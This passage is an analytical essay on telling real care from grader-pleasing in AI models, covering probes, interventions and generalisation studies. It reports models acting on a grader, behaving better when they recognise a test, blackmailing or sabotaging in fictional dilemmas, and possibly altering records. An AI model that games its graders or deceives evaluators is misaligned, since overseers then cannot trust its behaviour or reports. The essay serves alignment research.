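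If a model recognizes that it is being tested, a good result becomes less trustworthy, because the model has an obvious reason to seem kinder than it is. A bad result usually remains informative, since a model seldom has a reason to seem less kind.

A model's written reasoning can reveal some of its motives, but not all. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Written reasoning also becomes a weaker check on motives as models get better at reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

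### Intervening inside the network

Researchers can also check whether the helper's network represents the patient's welfare. They would record the network's internal activity when the patient is hungry and when he is not, then train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict from that activity whether he is hungry. The lamp has to vary independently of his hunger in these examples, or the probe may detect the lamp instead.

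A working probe shows that the helper has information about the patient's hunger, which is cognitive empathy at most. To find out whether the helper acts on that information, researchers have to change it. Call the helper's internal representation of hunger h, and its representation of the reward it expects for feeding the patient g. If researchers switch h from "hungry" to "fed" and leave the lamp on, a helper that follows the lamp keeps feeding the patient. A helper that cares about the patient stops. A helper that wants to please the grader also stops, because it uses hunger to predict reward, so changing h also changes g.

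The decisive experiment changes either g or h while holding the other constant. If g stays high and h is switched to "fed", a carer stops feeding the patient and a grader-pleaser continues. If h stays at "hungry" and g is lowered, the carer continues and the grader-pleaser stops. This is the first section's comparison, in which W changes while u stays the same, but made inside the agent. Researchers can also run it during the agent's ordinary work, when there is no test to recognise.

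Anthropic has tested whether its models represent a grader internally and act on that representation. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, the researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader. This changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model had been acting on the representation.

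The same method could be harder to apply to welfare. A grader often has definite signs, such as a test script, but a person's welfare has many parts, and the model may have no single representation of it. The probe might instead detect a representation of complaints, or of what the person would like to hear. Strong interventions can also push a network into states it never enters on its own, where its behaviour is weak evidence of its usual motives. As with self-other overlap, an internal change that improves the model's conduct doesn't establish that the model now cares.

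### Does good behaviour carry over?

An agent that really cares about the recipient should also act on that care in situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far good behaviour carries over after different kinds of training. They put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of runs.

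The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the misbehaviour that the test detects and leaves most of the underlying problem.

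A different set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, did better. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as with about 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas, and better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the constitutional documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

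Advising a user about a dilemma looks very different from facing one, so the model must have learned something broader than a rule against blackmail. But what it learned could still depend on a cue. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. If a model behaves well only while playing a particular character, its good behavior depends on that cue. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training encourages this.

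OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about health, education and other subjects to reward honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, including under pressure or competing incentives. It found evidence that the benefits can extend beyond the training. This is encouraging for helpful behaviour, but because a grader rewarded displays of concern, a model that had only learned to please the grader would have shown them too.

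Lindsey is less hopeful overall, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best and also reported several that did not. Together they suggest that good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but that a developer should not assume it will until tests confirm it.

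### Does the motive matter if the behaviour is reliable?

One view is that the difference between care and learned strategy does not matter. A patient who gets his meals on time is equally well fed whether the helper cares about him or has learned a good strategy, and hospitals already rely on wages and inspections without knowing what every nurse wants. On this view, talk of an agent's motives is useful only for predicting what it will do. If two helpers would act alike in every possible situation, no other difference between them could affect the patient's health.

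The opposing view is that motive matters because nobody observes every possible situation. If a helper makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, but only in situations like those in the trials. If the lamp was on in all of them, we can't predict from the result what happens when the bulb fails, but we could from a correct account of the helper's motive.

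Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the most serious version of this problem. Developers need an AI to reject opportunities for catastrophic action, but they cannot safely test this by giving it a real one, so they have to infer what it would do from its behaviour in safe situations. Carlsmith proposes making sure that the AI follows instructions in safe situations and isn't faking good behaviour, then studying how its behaviour generalises until developers can justifiably predict what it will do in dangerous ones. If that succeeded, they might not need to know whether the AI cared about anyone. But determining whether the AI is faking partly requires understanding its motives, and Carlsmith expects to need tools for looking inside the model as well as behavioural tests.

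So the disagreement is mostly about how anyone could know that behaviour is reliable. In a well-staffed ward, where nurses would soon notice a missed meal, evidence from ordinary work may be enough. The distinction would show in other cases:

- The grader is absent or can no longer affect the helper, so good behaviour has stopped paying.
- The patient has dementia and no longer asks for food, so the usual signs of hunger are missing.
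- The grader is mistaken, for instance because the patient's chart prescribes a food that makes him choke.
- The helper finds an easier way to get a good score, such as altering the records.

A helper with a care-like drive has a reason to look after the patient in all four cases. One that has learned only to please its grader has a reason only if it expects someone to find out. But care would not always be the safer motive. If the patient is a competent adult who refuses his dinner, a helper that cares only about his welfare has a reason to keep pressing him, while one that has learned to do as he asks will take the plate away.
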